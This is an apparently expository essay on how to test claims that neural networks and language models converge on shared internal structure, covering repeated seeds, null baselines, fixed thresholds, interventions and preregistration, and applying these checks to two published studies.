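Researchers routinely test whether a design choice matters by changing it and holding the others fixed. To support a claim of convergence, they would train each version with several random seeds and also vary choices that seem unrelated to the task.

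In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small language model, most of them 50 times each, and matched each attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies the penalty on large weights separately, made the heads substantially more similar across runs. They note that such choices may have no appreciable effect on performance. Anyone claiming that attention heads recur should therefore say which optimiser was used.

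The starting point also matters, because two choices may work only together. Dordek's one-layer network, for example, needs both an inhibitory surround and nonnegative weights to produce hexagons. Someone who started with neither and tested each one separately would conclude that neither matters.

It is therefore better to start from a setting in which the structure appears and remove one ingredient at a time. If theory suggests that two ingredients interact, testing all four combinations takes little extra work. Testing every combination of all the choices soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations. Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that testing every choice that might have caused a result is often hard, and they suggest simplifying the network until theory can identify the choices that matter.

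### Structure already present in the target

Schaeffer and colleagues write that modellers should not present a tuning curve as their main achievement if the training target implicitly included it. They ask modellers to describe the conditions under which the tuning does and does not emerge. Their advice can become a procedure for checking the training target, although such checks are not standard practice.

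For a network that reports position, the first step is to calculate how similar the target is at every pair of positions and find the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. If the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues have the same spacing as the lattice, the target is a likely source of the lattice. The next step is to train a simple network on the same target without the task, as Dordek and colleagues did when they left out movement. Finally, the researcher can switch to a target that gives the same information in another form, such as plain coordinates.

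In large models, the training data and the test inputs can play a similar role. Comparing untrained networks on the same inputs shows how much similarity the inputs produce by themselves. Training models on non-overlapping sets of text or images would test whether the similarity depends on shared examples. If the models' representations were still similar, the similarity could come from more general regularities in the data.

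### A fair null and a fixed threshold

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, spots in its brain appeared to respond, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false positives in AI research, where probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

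The paper recommends running the full analysis on such networks and comparing the results. It also suggests narrower controls, such as resetting one block of a trained network or applying a random rotation to its activity. A rotation preserves geometry but scrambles the tuning of individual units, so a result that does not change under rotation cannot be evidence about individual units.

Each measure needs its own null baseline. Grid scores need to be compared with scores from smooth noise maps, and similarity scores between models with scores from shuffled inputs. In one eight-layer design, the average head-matching score of Bali and colleagues was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to 0.70 in the fifth. A general rule of thumb can't establish whether 0.70 is high, because that depends on what unrelated heads would score.

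The score uses cosine similarity to compare tables of how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. The first token can attend only to itself, so that entry is the same for every head. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous one, their tables overlap only in this entry, and the cosine for a prompt of n tokens is 1/n, which is 0.20 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. This may account for part of the sharp fall in similarity that Bali and colleagues found as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Choosing the best match among 8 or 16 heads also raises the score, so the null distribution has to include that choice.

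Researchers should also set the threshold from the null distribution before they score the trained networks. If each of ten independent analyses has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 per cent.

In psychology, an established way to prevent this is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Several papers have adapted it to machine learning. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests stating in advance the range of settings a search will cover. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers also report how many prompt versions they tried beforehand. The equivalent for hexagonal units would be reporting how many targets and architectures a team tried before lattices appeared.

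### Testing use and making predictions

Interventions are established practice in interpretability, but their controls are easy to get wrong. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of attention heads from the model Pythia 1B had an unexpectedly large effect. Eight more random sets showed that the effect depended mostly on which heads were chosen. The paper recommends using at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or surprising effect.

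A removal that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because another part of the network may take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. More targeted interventions help. For example, Stander and colleagues' account predicted which sign reversals would destroy accuracy, not merely that damage would reduce it. To claim that several networks share a mechanism, researchers need to make the same intervention in each.

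The most direct test of a convergence claim is to predict what a new architecture or target will produce before training the network. The theory of hexagonal units correctly predicted which difference-of-Gaussians targets would fail, but was mostly wrong about which would succeed. Both results are more informative than getting a lattice from another network designed to produce one.

### Two claims put to the checks

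Wang and colleagues claim that grid and place cells robustly coexist in a network that predicts its next sensation, which is a claim about the tuning of individual units. Gröger and colleagues claim that large models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning that the same inputs lie close together in different models. The table shows what the main text of each paper reports and whether each check is established practice.

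| Check | Standing of the check | Wang and colleagues | Gröger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Proposed in interpretability | Clear | Clear |
| Runs and successes | Established | 10 seeds for the main setting, 1 for each setting in the sweep | 204 pairs of existing models, no repeated training |
| One change at a time | Established | Three ingredients, one count for each change | Several model families, which differ in many ways at once |
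| Structure in the target | Inferred from the hexagon dispute | Target has no place cells or surrounds | No test of shared training data |
| Suitable null | Established in statistics | No smooth-noise comparison | Shuffled captions, including the search over layers |
| Fixed threshold | Established in psychology, rare in machine learning | 0.3, relaxed to 0.1 for the sweep | 5 per cent, with a correction for many comparisons |
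| Intervention | Established in interpretability | Changes to training, no removal of trained units | None |
| New prediction | Established in science | Place cells stay put when walls change | Same pattern in video models, not framed as a prediction |

Wang and colleagues write that all their networks with different seeds developed periodic units resembling grid cells. Ten successes in ten runs would put the true rate above 69 per cent for that setting, which supports saying that such networks usually develop these units, but not that they almost always do. The average number of grid-like units is less certain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 44.

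The most serious gap is the lack of a null comparison, without which some of the ten successes may not be real. The classification requires a grid-like unit to have at least four firing fields, which excludes the single triangular field and the three-field pattern that can score highly without a lattice. But smooth noise can easily have four or more bumps. Scoring noise maps with the same procedure would take little work, as would silencing the grid-like units to see whether the network's predictions get worse.

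Two grid maps in the model merge after a wall is removed. The results section presents this as a prediction, but the abstract seems to list it among effects already observed in animals. It can count as new evidence only if nobody had measured it in animals before the team built the model.

Gröger and colleagues' main strength is their statistical testing, which is the main weakness of Wang and colleagues' work. Their null distribution includes every step of the analysis, and they reached the same conclusion at other significance levels. They acknowledge that similarity has no absolute scale, so they report evidence for convergence rather than proof of it. They also note that shuffling assumes the examples are interchangeable, which is false if the examples come in related groups.

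The second limit suggests a stricter test, which is to shuffle captions only within topics. Two models can score higher than they would with completely shuffled captions just by separating animals from buildings. Shuffling within topics would test whether they also agree about which animals are alike.

There are also few independent models. The 204 pairs come from 12 language models and 17 vision models, and pairs that share a model are not independent. If we treat the 12 language models as independent, the correlation of 0.84 between capability and shared neighbours has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.51 to 0.95. The calibrated correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA has an interval of about −0.17 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with either no growth in global similarity or a strong trend. The evidence that the two measures differ is somewhat stronger than the overlapping intervals suggest,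 because both come from the same models.

### Models that nobody can retrain many times

No laboratory will train its largest model 72 times to support a claim about its internal structure, but researchers can use families of smaller models that differ only in seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes. *DataDecide* (2025) covers more sizes and 25 collections of training text, but fewer seeds.

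| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Seeds per size |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | one size | 25 |
| GPT-2 runs | 124 and 355 million | 5 |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10 |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | 3 for each text collection |
| Llama-2-7B runs (not public) | 7 billion | 10 |

In the PolyPythias, training followed a similar course for most seeds, but two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in their loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Two in ten is compatible with a true rate from 2.5 to 56 per cent. The new seeds change both the starting weights and how training text is grouped into batches, so either could cause a difference between runs.

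Models with similar accuracy also gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ended at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent.

If all 50 PolyPythias showed a structure, and the true rate were the same at every size, that rate would be above 93 per cent. The result would apply only to models of up to 410 million parameters, which are far smaller than current frontier models. A trend across the five sizes would give some reason to extrapolate to larger models, but a new kind of structure could still appear in them.

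When researchers cannot retrain the model, they can at least repeat the analysis. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature sparse autoencoder five times on the same language model. On average, 93 per cent of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Paulo and Belrose's much larger autoencoders. The method therefore gives stable results on that model, though another model might have different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers always report this kind of stability.

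Replication is also becoming cheaper. In *Mechanist* (2026), AI systems tested claims from 16 recent interpretability papers without access to the papers or their code. Systems like these could run many of the controls that researchers now leave out, though training large models would still be expensive.

If none of this is possible, researchers can make the narrower claim that two particular models share a structure. They need a good null to support it, and an intervention if the claim is about mechanism, but they don't need to estimate how often other models would have the structure.

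### Conditional results and early discoveries

A result can be informative even if it holds only under certain conditions, as some researchers point out. A structure can pass these checks without appearing everywhere, as long as the claim includes the conditions under which it appears. For example, path integration does not produce hexagonal units in general, but nonnegative networks trained on a suitable centre-surround target often develop them. From this narrower claim, other researchers can learn what to vary, and neuroscientists can learn what to look for in the brain.

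Strict standards could also prevent real discoveries. Cueva and Wei classified their units by eye, without a null distribution, and their paper still led to productive research. Small samples can also cause researchers to abandon a real effect. If a structure appears in 40 per cent of runs, a researcher who does only three runs has a 22 per cent chance of never seeing it.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) also raises the concern that supervisors may steer students away from exploratory work if preregistration becomes a mark of quality. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) partly addresses this concern by exempting exploratory studies, as long as researchers label them as exploratory. Lan and colleagues likewise want minimal guidelines that researchers can revise, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

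The objection is strongest when all eight checks are required of a first report. An exploratory paper can describe an unexpected pattern, give the number of runs and failed attempts, and compare its scores with noise, all with little extra work. Repeated training, changes of target and interventions can follow in later work. They become necessary when someone claims that the pattern is common, that the task causes it, or that different systems use it in the same way.
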